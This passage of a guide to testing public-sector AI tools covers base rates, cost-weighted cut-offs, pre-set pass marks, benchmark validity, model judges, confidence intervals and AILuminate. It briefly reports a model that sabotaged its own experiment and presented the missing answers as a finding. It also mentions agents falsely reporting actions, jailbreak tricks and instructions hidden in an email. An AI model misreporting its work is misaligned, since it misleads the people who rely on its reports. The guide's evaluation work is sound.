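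The purpose statement should include a reason for using AI. CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) asks UK police forces to name the specific problem and justify using AI over conventional methods. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of criminal justice tools in the UK, called for developers and users to document how a tool would achieve its goal compared with other options.

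Organisations can easily comply with such a request on paper. The UK government's transparency records have a field for non-algorithmic alternatives, but an organisation may fill it in by describing how it used to do the work. *Registration Inbox AI*, a record from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO) about a tool that handles incoming emails, states in this field that staff previously read and answered the emails by hand. A web form with fixed categories might have sorted the requests just as well, but readers can't tell from the field whether anyone considered one.

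### Choosing a comparator

The comparator should normally be what the organisation would do without the system. This is often current practice, but it may be a cheaper tool, such as a keyword search of the council's case notes. Somebody has to measure the comparator in either case.

New York's police pay for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones used to detect gunfire, and defend it partly by saying that it gets officers to a scene faster than an emergency call does. The police had not compared the two response times, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* did. In June 2023, officers took 3 minutes 50 seconds on average to reach the scene of a ShotSpotter alert, and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a call about shots outdoors. Saving 1 minute 38 seconds may well matter to someone who has been shot, but it is about a third of the five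 minutes claimed in public data.

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and one aim was to outperform the city's own caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and aggregate results, found that the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the 2023 pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city could have kept the comparison by leaving a random share of applications with the caseworkers, or by running the model alongside them without acting on its output, which the ICO calls "ghost mode".

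### How a tool that is 95 per cent accurate can be mostly wrong

Suppose an office uses a tool to screen 10,000 cases, of which 100, or 1 per cent, are the kind it is looking for. The tool catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495 cases, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are right. Its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 cases correctly, but a tool that flagged no cases would be 99 per cent accurate.

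The flags are mostly wrong because true cases are rare, so the 5 per cent of other cases that the tool wrongly flags outnumber the 90 per cent of true cases that it catches. If half of the cases were true, about 95 per cent of the same tool's flags would be right. A supplier that tested the tool on a set like this could honestly report that figure, but a buyer with 1 per cent true cases would find that only 15 per cent of the flags were right.

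The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) therefore advises against relying on overall accuracy and recommends measures such as precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (another word for sensitivity). Here precision is 15 per cent and recall is 90 per cent. These figures are not enough to decide whether the tool is worth using, because that also depends on how bad each kind of error is.

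### From the costs of error to a cut-off

Many tools produce a probability for each case, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the tool flags the case. Call the probability p, the cost of a false alarm C_FP (for "false positive") and the cost of a miss C_FN (for "false negative"). Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

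p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The office should then flag any case with more than a one in ten chance of guilt, even if it is probably innocent.

The same weights can be used to compare whole systems. The table counts a false alarm as one unit and a miss as nine. It also includes invented figures for the office's present staff, who catch 60 of the 100 true cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other cases.

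| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10 | 495 | 95.0% | 585 |
| Flag nobody | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 900 |
| Present staff | 40 | 99 | 98.6% | 459 |

Using the tool is better than doing nothing but worse than relying on the staff. It would be better than the staff only if a miss were more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

The formula assumes that every false alarm does about the same harm, that the office can follow up every flag, and that the tool's scores are real probabilities. Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how the last assumption can fail. It sent applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation. If the scores were real probabilities, that cut-off would treat a needless investigation as slightly worse than a missed case. But more than half of the cases in the training data were positive, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per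 cent of real applicants. If the true rates were 50 per cent in the training data and 7 per cent among applicants, and the two groups were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9 per cent. The cut-off would then make sense only if a missed case were about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the pilot mostly produced more. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low.

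### Who is entitled to set the costs

A data scientist can show what follows from each cut-off but has no special authority to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable to avoid one missed case. The supplier has no such authority either, although it in effect makes that decision when it sets a default. Raji and colleagues recount that Amazon promoted its face-recognition service with cut-offs of 80 or 85 per cent. The American Civil Liberties Union then ran the service at its default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use 95 or 99 per cent. At least one police customer said it hadn't known that it needed to change the default.

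The person who answers for the decision that the tool feeds should decide how serious each kind of error is, within whatever limits the law sets. In a council that might be the director of the service, or the elected members if the tool will affect thousands of residents. They should first hear from the people who will bear the errors, because those people weigh them differently. In the ICO's example of software that filters CVs, an employer that wrongly rejects a good candidate still has other applicants, but the candidate loses a job. An employer that counts only its own losses will reject too many people.

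The choice of error measure also determines who bears the burden of mistakes. In Smart Check's first version, the tool wrongly flagged 18 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 14 per cent of Dutch ones. But 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were innocent, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. Amsterdam chose to equalise the first measure because it was most concerned about the harm of a needless investigation. That is a defensible political judgement, and the city made it openly. A council representing the residents most affected advised on the project, and the elected city council, which shared its concerns, made the final decision to end it, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

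### Fixing the mark before anyone sees the results

The cut-off determines which cases the tool flags, and the pass mark determines whether the organisation uses the tool. In the example above, the office might require the tool to catch at least 85 of every 100 true cases and to have a lower weighted error total than the staff. The tool meets the first condition but fails the second, because its total is 585 and the staff's is 459. If the office had not agreed beforehand how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, a manager who wanted the tool approved could look at the results and decide that a miss is 15 times as bad. The totals would then be 645 for the tool and 699 for the staff, and the tool would pass. Fifteen may be a reasonable figure, but nobody could tell whether the manager chose it for that reason or to get the tool approved.

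A worthless tool can also look good by luck if the team is allowed to choose its measure after seeing the results. If the tool has a one in 20 chance of looking good on any single measure, and the team tries ten independent measures, the chance that it looks good on at least one is about 40 per cent.

The ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, part of its audit guidance (now under review after a change in the law), tells organisations to put target accuracy rates, tolerances for error and minimum success criteria in the test plan, and to have senior managers sign off the results. Those managers should also sign the pass mark before the test starts. The signed page should give the version of the system, the measure, the comparator, the costs and who set them, the required result, and what happens if the system misses it. The plan should also state how many cases to test and which ones. The page should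 be dated so that an outsider can check that the mark was set before the test. An organisation may change the mark for a good reason, but it should record the old one, have the same person sign the new one and test again on fresh cases.

An outsider can spot some failures by comparing dates to see whether the required result changed after the first test. If it did, someone should have to explain why. British police, for example, reversed a stricter face-matching threshold after it produced fewer leads.

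Stated purposes also widen to fit what a tool turns out to do. The MHRA calls this "function creep" when makers add features until the evidence no longer matches the statement of purpose. A deployer can widen a tool's purpose without changing the software, for example if the council's managers start using summaries of case notes to decide which families to visit first.

In other cases the organisation measures something other than its aim. The openresearch.amsterdam account describes Smart Check's pilot as positive on its chosen metrics, while Lighthouse Reports found that there were more investigations, but that they were hardly any more likely to uncover a problem. Both findings could be true if the metrics did not cover the aims. The City of Amsterdam's public register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, was last edited in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended, and still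 states that the model picks out applications better than staff do.

New York's contract with ShotSpotter fixed a pass mark in advance but used a poor measure. It required a score of 90 per cent, calculated by dividing the number of alerts, including false ones, by the number of alerts plus missed shootings. False alarms therefore raise the score. In June 2023 police responded to 940 alerts, confirmed 122 as shootings, or 13 per cent, and spent about 427 hours on the others. In March 2022 ShotSpotter sent 107 alerts in Manhattan and missed 15 shootings, which gave it a score of 88 per cent. If car backfires had set off 28 more alerts, the score would have risen to 90 per cent.

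The NYPD makes a fair objection that an unconfirmed ShotSpotter alert may still have been a shooting, but it doesn't track how many of these alerts it later confirms. The figures needed to calculate the wasted hours were in two data sets that someone had to match by hand. When the New York City Comptroller recommended publishing the share of alerts that led to confirmed shootings, the NYPD replied that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it, according to the Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*.

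## Testing whether the system does its job

Once someone has signed off on the pass mark, the organisation decides what it can learn from public benchmarks, builds test items from its own work and chooses how to score them. It then runs the system in the form staff will use, works out how uncertain the result is, and tries the system on live work. The early steps matter most, because careful statistics can't make up for testing the wrong cases.

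### What a public benchmark can settle

Public benchmarks are useful for narrowing the choice of models. If the council from the earlier example has six candidates for its case-note tool, published scores on summarising long documents may let it drop three in an afternoon. The scores don't show whether a social worker can prepare for a home visit using the tool's summaries, because nobody designed the benchmarks to test that.

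Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A benchmark of "medical reasoning" built from multiple-choice exam questions may mostly measure textbook recall. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, therefore recommends testing a medical documentation system on clinician-patient summaries instead.

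The mismatch can be harder to spot. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic measured how often two of its Claude models searched the web when given more than 600 prompts about candidates, dates and voting procedures. The models searched 92 and 95 per cent of the time, and the company concluded that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But a model that searched, found an old deadline and repeated it would have counted as a success.

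A benchmark can also lose its validity after publication. Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers instead of working them out. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this by writing new school arithmetic problems to match those in GSM8K, a well-known benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the best models of the time barely dropped.

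A developer can tune a model to a benchmark even if the test questions haven't leaked. If it tries many versions of the model and keeps whichever scores best, it will end up with one that suits the quirks of the benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a school student to the SAT.

Keeping test items secret prevents most contamination and makes tuning harder. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that scores models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers and domain experts can contribute data sets and get comparative scores for leading models in return. A group of hospitals might find that worthwhile, though the scores would measure the models and not the systems the hospitals buy.

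### Reviews of benchmark quality

Researchers who have reviewed individual benchmarks have mostly found them inadequate. *BetterBench* (2024), by Anka Reuel and colleagues at Stanford, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and outsiders could not easily reproduce the results. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a team led by Andrew Bean at the Oxford Internet Institute had 29 reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models.

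Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now issues verdicts on individual benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list eight from October, of which one was verified, three were flawed, and four had too little information for a verdict. Eight is too few to generalise from, but if specialists can't tell whether half of these benchmarks are sound, a procurement officer reading a supplier's brochure is unlikely to be able to.

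### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch has also tried giving its own work to AI. In the October 2026 version, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues regard that as failure, because any of this work would have been rejected or sent back if a human had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do.

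Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A buyer who relied on the index would have missed this difference between the top two models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

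Epoch's test is small and covers only its own work, and staff graded it by hand. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. That makes sense for tracking progress, but the average now understates how much of Epoch's work AI can already do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. In the same month, it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be right about the work they cover, but neither covers child-protection files, so the council has to build its own test.

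### Singapore's pilot with 17 applications

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* is one of the fullest public accounts of testing finished applications. It reports the results of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places.

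The AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model, or a model that also handles other media such as images.
- It had to be live or on its way to going live, which ruled out proofs of concept.
- The exercise had to consist of technical testing, not a check on whether the organisation followed procedures.
- The testers had to examine the application and not only the model underneath it.
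- The testing firm could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application.

The 17 case studies spanned ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Twelve applications served the organisation's staff and five served outsiders. In 12 of the 17, the output went to a person before it had any effect. Some applications summarised or translated documents, some extracted data or answered questions from a store of files, and others wrote code or carried out multi-step tasks.

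The participants found it hard to decide what to test. Most were interested in accuracy, robustness, rules specific to their use, and whether the application might produce harmful content. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check outward-facing applications for harmful content. They mostly used test data specific to the application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated edge cases.

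No organisation had the right test data ready, and even those with live applications needed people and AI tools to produce realistic, hostile and unusual cases. Testers learned that checking only the final output may not be enough, and that they needed to inspect intermediate steps to locate a fault. Human graders could not keep up with the volume, so many teams used language models as judges, which introduced new risks. The AI Verify Foundation found that human experts were critical at every stage.

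The pilot is good evidence about what testers find difficult, but weaker evidence about which methods work. It gathered practitioners' experience but did not compare how many faults different methods caught in the same application. It also aimed to lay the foundations of a market for outside testing, and many participants sell such testing.

A successor to the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, continues the work, and Singapore AISI presents both as practical examples of its testing procedure. Its 2026 guide confirms the pilot's main difficulties, describing good test data as "harder than it looks" and the quality of automated graders as "a big challenge". It adds that results depend so much on context that testers still have no good way to compare one deployment with another, which is a problem for any regulator hoping to do so.

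### Building test items from real work

The council could build a test from its years of case notes by drawing 200 home visits at random from the past year. For each visit, it would take the notes as they stood the day before, because later entries would give the tool information the visitor didn't have. An experienced social worker would then list what had changed since the previous visit and what the visitor needed to know. The social worker should write the list before seeing the tool's summary, which would otherwise influence what seems important.

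A random sample contains few unusual cases. Singapore AISI suggests first mapping the categories of case and then choosing enough items from each, starting with a small batch to catch problems early. The council might include extra files in which two families share a surname, or a key fact appears only in a forwarded email. When it reports an overall figure, it has to weight each category by its real share of cases.

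The weighting of cases can change the result. Suppose the tool succeeds on 90 per cent of short files and 60 per cent of long ones. If one test file in ten is long, the tool scores 87 per cent on the test. But if four in ten of the council's families have long files, the relevant success rate is 78 per cent.

When there are too few real cases, testers can use a language model to generate variations on a good set of genuine ones. Experts should check the variations, and testers should compare them with logs of real use, because generated text tends to be tidier than what real users write. A tool that handles clean prose may fail on notes typed in a hurry.

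The council should then split the items. Its staff and the provider can use one part to improve the tool, and somebody outside the team keeps the other part locked away for the final test. Without a locked set, the council can mislead itself just by trying things. Suppose the team writes ten versions of the tool's instructions, each of which would succeed on 80 per cent of real cases. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 84 per cent on a 200-item test by luck alone. (Versions of one tool tend to fail on the same items, so the real effect would be smaller.)

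Private case notes are unlikely to be in any model's training data, but they could end up there if the provider keeps what the council sends and trains on it, as the contract in the earlier example allowed. In that case, the locked set can be used only once.

### Choosing how to score

Each scoring method suits some outputs and fails on others.

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Dates, names, required fields, whether the system called the right tool | Can't handle output that needs interpretation |
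| Word overlap with a reference text | Output where exact phrasing matters | Misses changes of meaning |
| Human experts | Anything that needs judgement | Slow and expensive |
| Model judge | Large volumes of free text | Inconsistent, and may share the tested system's biases |

Word overlap is a poor choice for the council because sentences with opposite meanings can share nearly all their words, as in "The father has returned home" and "The father has not returned home". Singapore AISI recommends combining methods, with fixed rules for whatever is objective and a model judge for the rest. The council could use a rule to check that every date in a summary appears in the notes, and a model judge or an expert to decide whether the summary includes each change on the social worker's list.

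Scoring intermediate steps shows where a failure began. The case-note tool first searches for relevant notes and then summarises the ones it finds. If a summary leaves out an injury, either the search missed the note or the model left the injury out when summarising it, and the two faults need different repairs. The council can score the search separately by counting how often it retrieves the notes that the expert relied on.

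Agents carry out several steps on their own, so the tester should check the steps as well as the outcome. If the workflow is fixed, the tester can check whether the agent called its tools in the right order. An open-ended agent may reach the goal by an unexpected but valid route, so it is better to check milestones, such as whether it updated the right file. The tester should also compare what the agent did with what it reported, because an agent that falsely reports sending a referral is worse than one that stops with an error.

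### Calibrating a model judge against experts

A model judge can grade a thousand summaries overnight, and the AI Verify Foundation considers such judges necessary because human grading doesn't scale. But whether a particular judge's grades are reliable has to be tested on the task it will grade. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That is a good reason to avoid using a model to grade its own summaries or to judge whether the tool outperforms staff.

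To calibrate the judge, two experienced social workers first grade the same summaries without seeing each other's grades or the judge's. How often they agree indicates how much agreement to expect from the judge. They discuss the summaries they graded differently, settle on a final grade for each, and add their reasons to the grading criteria. The council uses some of these summaries to improve the judge's instructions and keeps the rest for a single check at the end.

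Suppose the final check covers 200 summaries, of which the experts accept 150 and reject 50. The judge accepts 144 of the 150 good summaries and 15 of the 50 bad ones, so it agrees with the experts on 179 of the 200, or about 90 per cent. This rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because a judge that accepted everything would reach 75 per cent, and this one accepts 30 per cent of the bad summaries.

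The council can correct for this. Let s be the share of good summaries that the judge accepts, here 0.96, and f the share of bad ones that it wrongly accepts, here 0.30. If t is the true share of good summaries in a new batch, the judge will accept a share

o = s × t + f × (1 − t),

which rearranges to

t = (o − f) / (s − f).

If the judge accepts 81 per cent of 1,000 new summaries, the corrected figure is t = 0.51 / 0.66, or about 77 per cent. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, the tool passes on the judge's raw figure but fails after the correction.

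The correction is uncertain because the estimate of f comes from only 50 bad summaries. The true value of f could plausibly lie between 19 and 44 per cent, which puts t between about 71 and 80 per cent. Having the experts grade more bad summaries would narrow that range, but grading another thousand summaries with the same judge would hardly change it. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new batch, so the council should repeat the check whenever the judge, its instructions or the tool changes.

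### Running the system as deployed

The test has to run on the whole system, in the version the organisation plans to use. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and safeguards switched on. If the system remembers earlier sessions, the test should include that memory. Outside services should behave as they do in real use, including when they return unusable data or nothing. The test must not touch live systems, however, because the council's agent could otherwise email a real family.

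A 2026 test of AI answers about elections led to a dispute on this point. Innovating for the Public Good, a US non-profit, commissioned a firm to put voters' questions to seven AI products before the midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers covering 63 close races. The testers used the exact wording of Google's top autocomplete searches, so the prompts came from real use.

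In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics contained outdated or wrong facts, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Gardner also reports wrong or outdated facts in about a third of Claude's answers to these questions, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR covered the findings in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

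Anthropic raised a fair objection. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an earlier generation of models, whose chat products sometimes answered voting questions more accurately than the developer versions did. The testers replied with a rerun on the web product, which largely answers the objection because voters mostly use that version. A rerun is most persuasive when the testers publish how many questions they repeated and compare the two error rates.

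For the council, unlike those voters, the developer interface is the one to test if its provider builds the case-note tool on it. Results from the public chatbot could make the tool look safer than it is.

The election test also shows why a scoring rule has to count failures to answer. When the testers asked the same voting questions in Spanish, 32 per cent of the responses were a refusal, an error or blank, compared with 14 per cent in English. A rule that counted only wrong answers would have missed this difference and given the best possible score to a product that refused every question.

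### How sure the result is

Suppose the case-note tool succeeds on 170 of the 200 locked items, or 85 per cent, and the pass mark is 80 per cent. Another random 200 visits would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval expresses this: if the council repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in every 100 of its 95 per cent intervals would contain the tool's true success rate. A common formula, the Wilson interval, is

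(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of items and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 200, it runs from 79.4 to 89.3 per cent. The interval includes rates below 80 per cent, so the result does not establish that the tool meets the pass mark.

It comes close, though, so the choice of method decides whether the tool passes. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a lower limit of 80.05 per cent, which just clears the mark. The tool also passes a one-sided test, which checks only whether the true rate is too low, because a tool with a true rate of exactly 80 per cent would score 170 or more only about four times in 100. All three methods are respectable, so the council has to name its method in the test plan, or somebody will choose it after seeing the score.

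A larger test would give a clearer answer. If the tool succeeded on 340 of 400 items, also 85 per cent, the Wilson interval would run from 81 to 88 per cent. If 40 of the original 200 items concerned families who use an interpreter, and the tool succeeded on 34 of them, the score would again be 85 per cent, but the interval would run from 71 to 93 per cent. The council could not claim on that evidence that the tool works equally well for those families.

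These formulas assume the items are independent. If the 200 items came from 20 families, with ten visits each, the tool would tend to do well or badly on all of a family's visits. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between items from the same family, the 200 items would carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 75 and 91 per cent.

### Accuracy on these items and accuracy on the work

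An interval also depends on what the score measures. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the test's fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions from which the test questions came. The two estimates can be the same number, but their uncertainty differs.

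Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and this is the only source of chance in benchmark accuracy. Generalised accuracy also depends on which questions the testers happened to draw. If W is the average variance between runs on the same question and B is the variance in difficulty between questions, then with n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the score is W/(nk) for benchmark accuracy and (B + W/k)/n for generalised accuracy. Running each question more often reduces the W term but not the B term.

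The table applies this to a tool with 85 per cent accuracy, assuming W is 0.03 and B is 0.0975. The margins are in percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, calculated with the simple textbook formula.

| Test | Margin on these items | Margin on the wider work |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run each | ± 2.4 | ± 4.9 |
| 200 items, five runs each | ± 1.1 | ± 4.5 |
| 1,000 items, one run each | ± 1.1 | ± 2.2 |

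The second and third tests both take 1,000 runs. By repeating the old items, the council gets a much more precise score on those items but learns little more about how the system will perform on next year's visits, which is what it cares about. A supplier who reports the narrow margin of error is not saying anything false, but a buyer could easily think it applies to their own cases.

NIST estimated both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy for 22 models on three benchmarks, and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in the first but not in the second. It also tried a more elaborate statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. This gave similar scores with narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions, some of which testers can check against the data.

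Repeated runs are still worth some of the budget, because they reveal inconsistency. In NIST's data, models averaged about 83 per cent on both a set of problems about simple tables and a set about whether arguments are logically valid, but their answers to the same question varied more on the arguments. If a tool always fails on the same kind of case, a deployer can often keep those cases away from it, but staff can't do this when the failures are unpredictable. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, scored them on 12 measures of reliability, and likewise concluded that accuracy is necessary but insufficient.

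### From the test to a pilot

A tool can pass tests on stored cases and still fail in use, so the last step is to try it on a limited amount of live work. NIST's evaluation programme ARIA tests at three levels: the model's claimed performance, its behaviour under deliberate attack, and its use by people in realistic conditions. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme includes human testers partly because they can reveal previously unknown effects. Field results are harder to reduce to a number. In its report on the first ARIA pilot, NIST lists the treatment of uncertainty in its combined score among the things it still has to develop.

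The council could begin in ghost mode, with social workers preparing for their visits as before. This carries little risk and checks whether the test results hold on real visits. If the tool succeeded on 85 per cent of the locked items but on only 74 per cent of this month's visits, the items probably did not represent the work, and the council should find out how they differ from the visits before going further.

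Next, the council lets social workers use the tool on a random half of their visits, which also shows how people work with it. The half is random because social workers would probably use the tool on the easy visits if they could choose. Before the pilot starts, the council should decide how long it will run and which events would end it early.

Small pilots can't confirm small improvements. Suppose social workers who prepare by hand find every important change before 80 per cent of visits, and the council hopes the tool will raise that to 85 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the council needs about 900 visits in each group. A team that makes 50 visits a month would take about three years to complete both groups.

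A month-long pilot can reveal practical failures that the stored test items missed. The tool may take four minutes to open on the laptops that social workers carry, or cost more per summary than the time it saves is worth. Singapore AISI counts speed and cost among the measures of whether a system is suitable. The council can turn each failure into a new test item and rerun it after every update to check that the fault has not returned.

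## Measuring the risk of harm

A pilot shows how often a tool fails, but some failures matter far more than others. If the council's case-note tool writes inadequate summaries for 15 visits in 100, most of them may only waste a social worker's time, while one may leave out a child's injury. To measure risk, the council has to count the harmful failures separately and work out their possible consequences.

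### From a list of hazards to a signature

The organisation first lists the hazards, or possible sources of harm, of this particular use and roughly estimates how likely and severe each one is. It tests for the worst of them, adds safeguards and tests again. A named person then accepts or refuses the risk that remains.

The council's list might start with the tool leaving out a report of violence, inventing an injury, or confusing two families with the same surname. The tool might also put a mother's new address into a summary that her violent ex-partner can later ask to see. A parent could hide instructions to the model in an email to the council, and the tool would read them along with the rest of the notes.

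Social workers will think of hazards that engineers miss, and past complaints will reveal more. Public records of failures elsewhere, such as the AI Incident Database, also help. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Because it leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, it is useful for finding hazards but can't show how common they are.

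The second test matters because safeguards often fail on the same cases as the tool. In the earlier example, the tool left a child's report of violence out of about 50 summaries a year, and the provider added a search to flag such reports. If the search finds nine reports in ten and fails independently of the tool, about five omissions a year get past both. But the tool and the search might both miss a neighbour's note that "he was going off at her again". If the search finds only half of the reports that the summaries leave out, about 25 omissions remain. The council needs to test the tool and the search together to learn which figure is closer.

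### How AILuminate works

A public risk benchmark can cover part of this work. One of the best documented is AILuminate, which the non-profit MLCommons developed with the AI Verify Foundation, the organisation that ran Singapore's pilot. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, v1.0, which MLCommons still listed as its safety benchmark in mid-2026.

AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots for twelve categories of hazardous content. Five can lead to physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction or high-yield explosives. Another five are non-physical hazards: other crimes, hate, defamation, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property. The remaining two, sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral), are hazards only in some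 settings, so a tester can leave them out.

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. MLCommons keeps them secret and gives developers a separate practice set of the same size. Half of the prompts are written as if from a malicious or vulnerable user who asks outright. The rest are written as if from someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The system answers one prompt at a time, with one answer each.

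A group of language models then marks each answer as violating the rules or not. MLCommons adapted some of these models for the task using answers that three human raters had labelled. It doesn't disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise build the same judges into a chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the judges. Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, and that this causes them to wrongly mark many harmless answers as violations.

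Most of the grades are relative to a reference score. To set it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and uses the worse of their two scores. The table shows how systems did in English, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

| Grade | Share of answers that violate the rules | Systems with this grade |
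|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | None |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | 4, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 8, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 2: Mistral Large and Ministral 8B, both without added moderation |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | 1: OLMo 7b |

All 15 systems use models from 2024, so the table is little help to anyone buying a system now. MLCommons has since tested many more, and reports a total of 109 models across its safety and security benchmarks in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. But it withheld the models' names in its newer results on deliberate attacks, and some providers opt out. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited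 benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

### What a grade leaves open

"Good" means about as safe as a good small model that anyone can download, which may or may not be safe enough. MLCommons calls the grade a "competitive level of safety" on its results page and the minimum acceptable level for a general-purpose chatbot in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* If small models improve, a system can drop a grade without having changed. Stanford HAI also reports "very good" for Mistral Large with guardrails, one grade higher than in MLCommons' English table, so anyone who quotes a grade should add its date.

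The charts in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft benchmark for deliberate attacks, show that a system can be graded "Good" when between 7.7 and 23.1 per cent of its answers are judged to break the rules. The true share is probably lower because the judges over-count violations, and few real users send prompts like these. Still, a director who sees the word "Good" is unlikely to imagine a rate as high as the top of that range.

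The rules also leave out things a deployer may care about. For medical advice, the judges check for a disclaimer but not whether the advice is correct, so an answer that recommends a dangerous dose passes if it adds "consult your doctor". AILuminate does not score usefulness either, so a chatbot that refused every request would score very well.

The gap is wider for the council, because none of the twelve categories covers a summary that omits a report of violence. The category on child sexual exploitation may even penalise accurate summaries, because it forbids answers that "describe" the sexual abuse of a child, as an accurate summary of some case notes must. The grade wouldn't apply to the council's tool anyway, because under MLCommons' policy a tested system counts as untested once it gets a new system prompt (the standing instructions a provider writes for the model).

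AILuminate is much more useful to an organisation that wants to offer a general chatbot to the public. The organisation can use the grades for individual hazards to rule out weak candidates, then test its own version.

### From a test rate to expected harm

A failure rate becomes easier to judge once someone has converted it into people harmed. A simple formula is

expected harm = N × r × (1 − c) × h,

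where N is the number of uses, r the failure rate, c the share of failures that staff catch in time, and h the chance that a failure they don't catch leads to harm.

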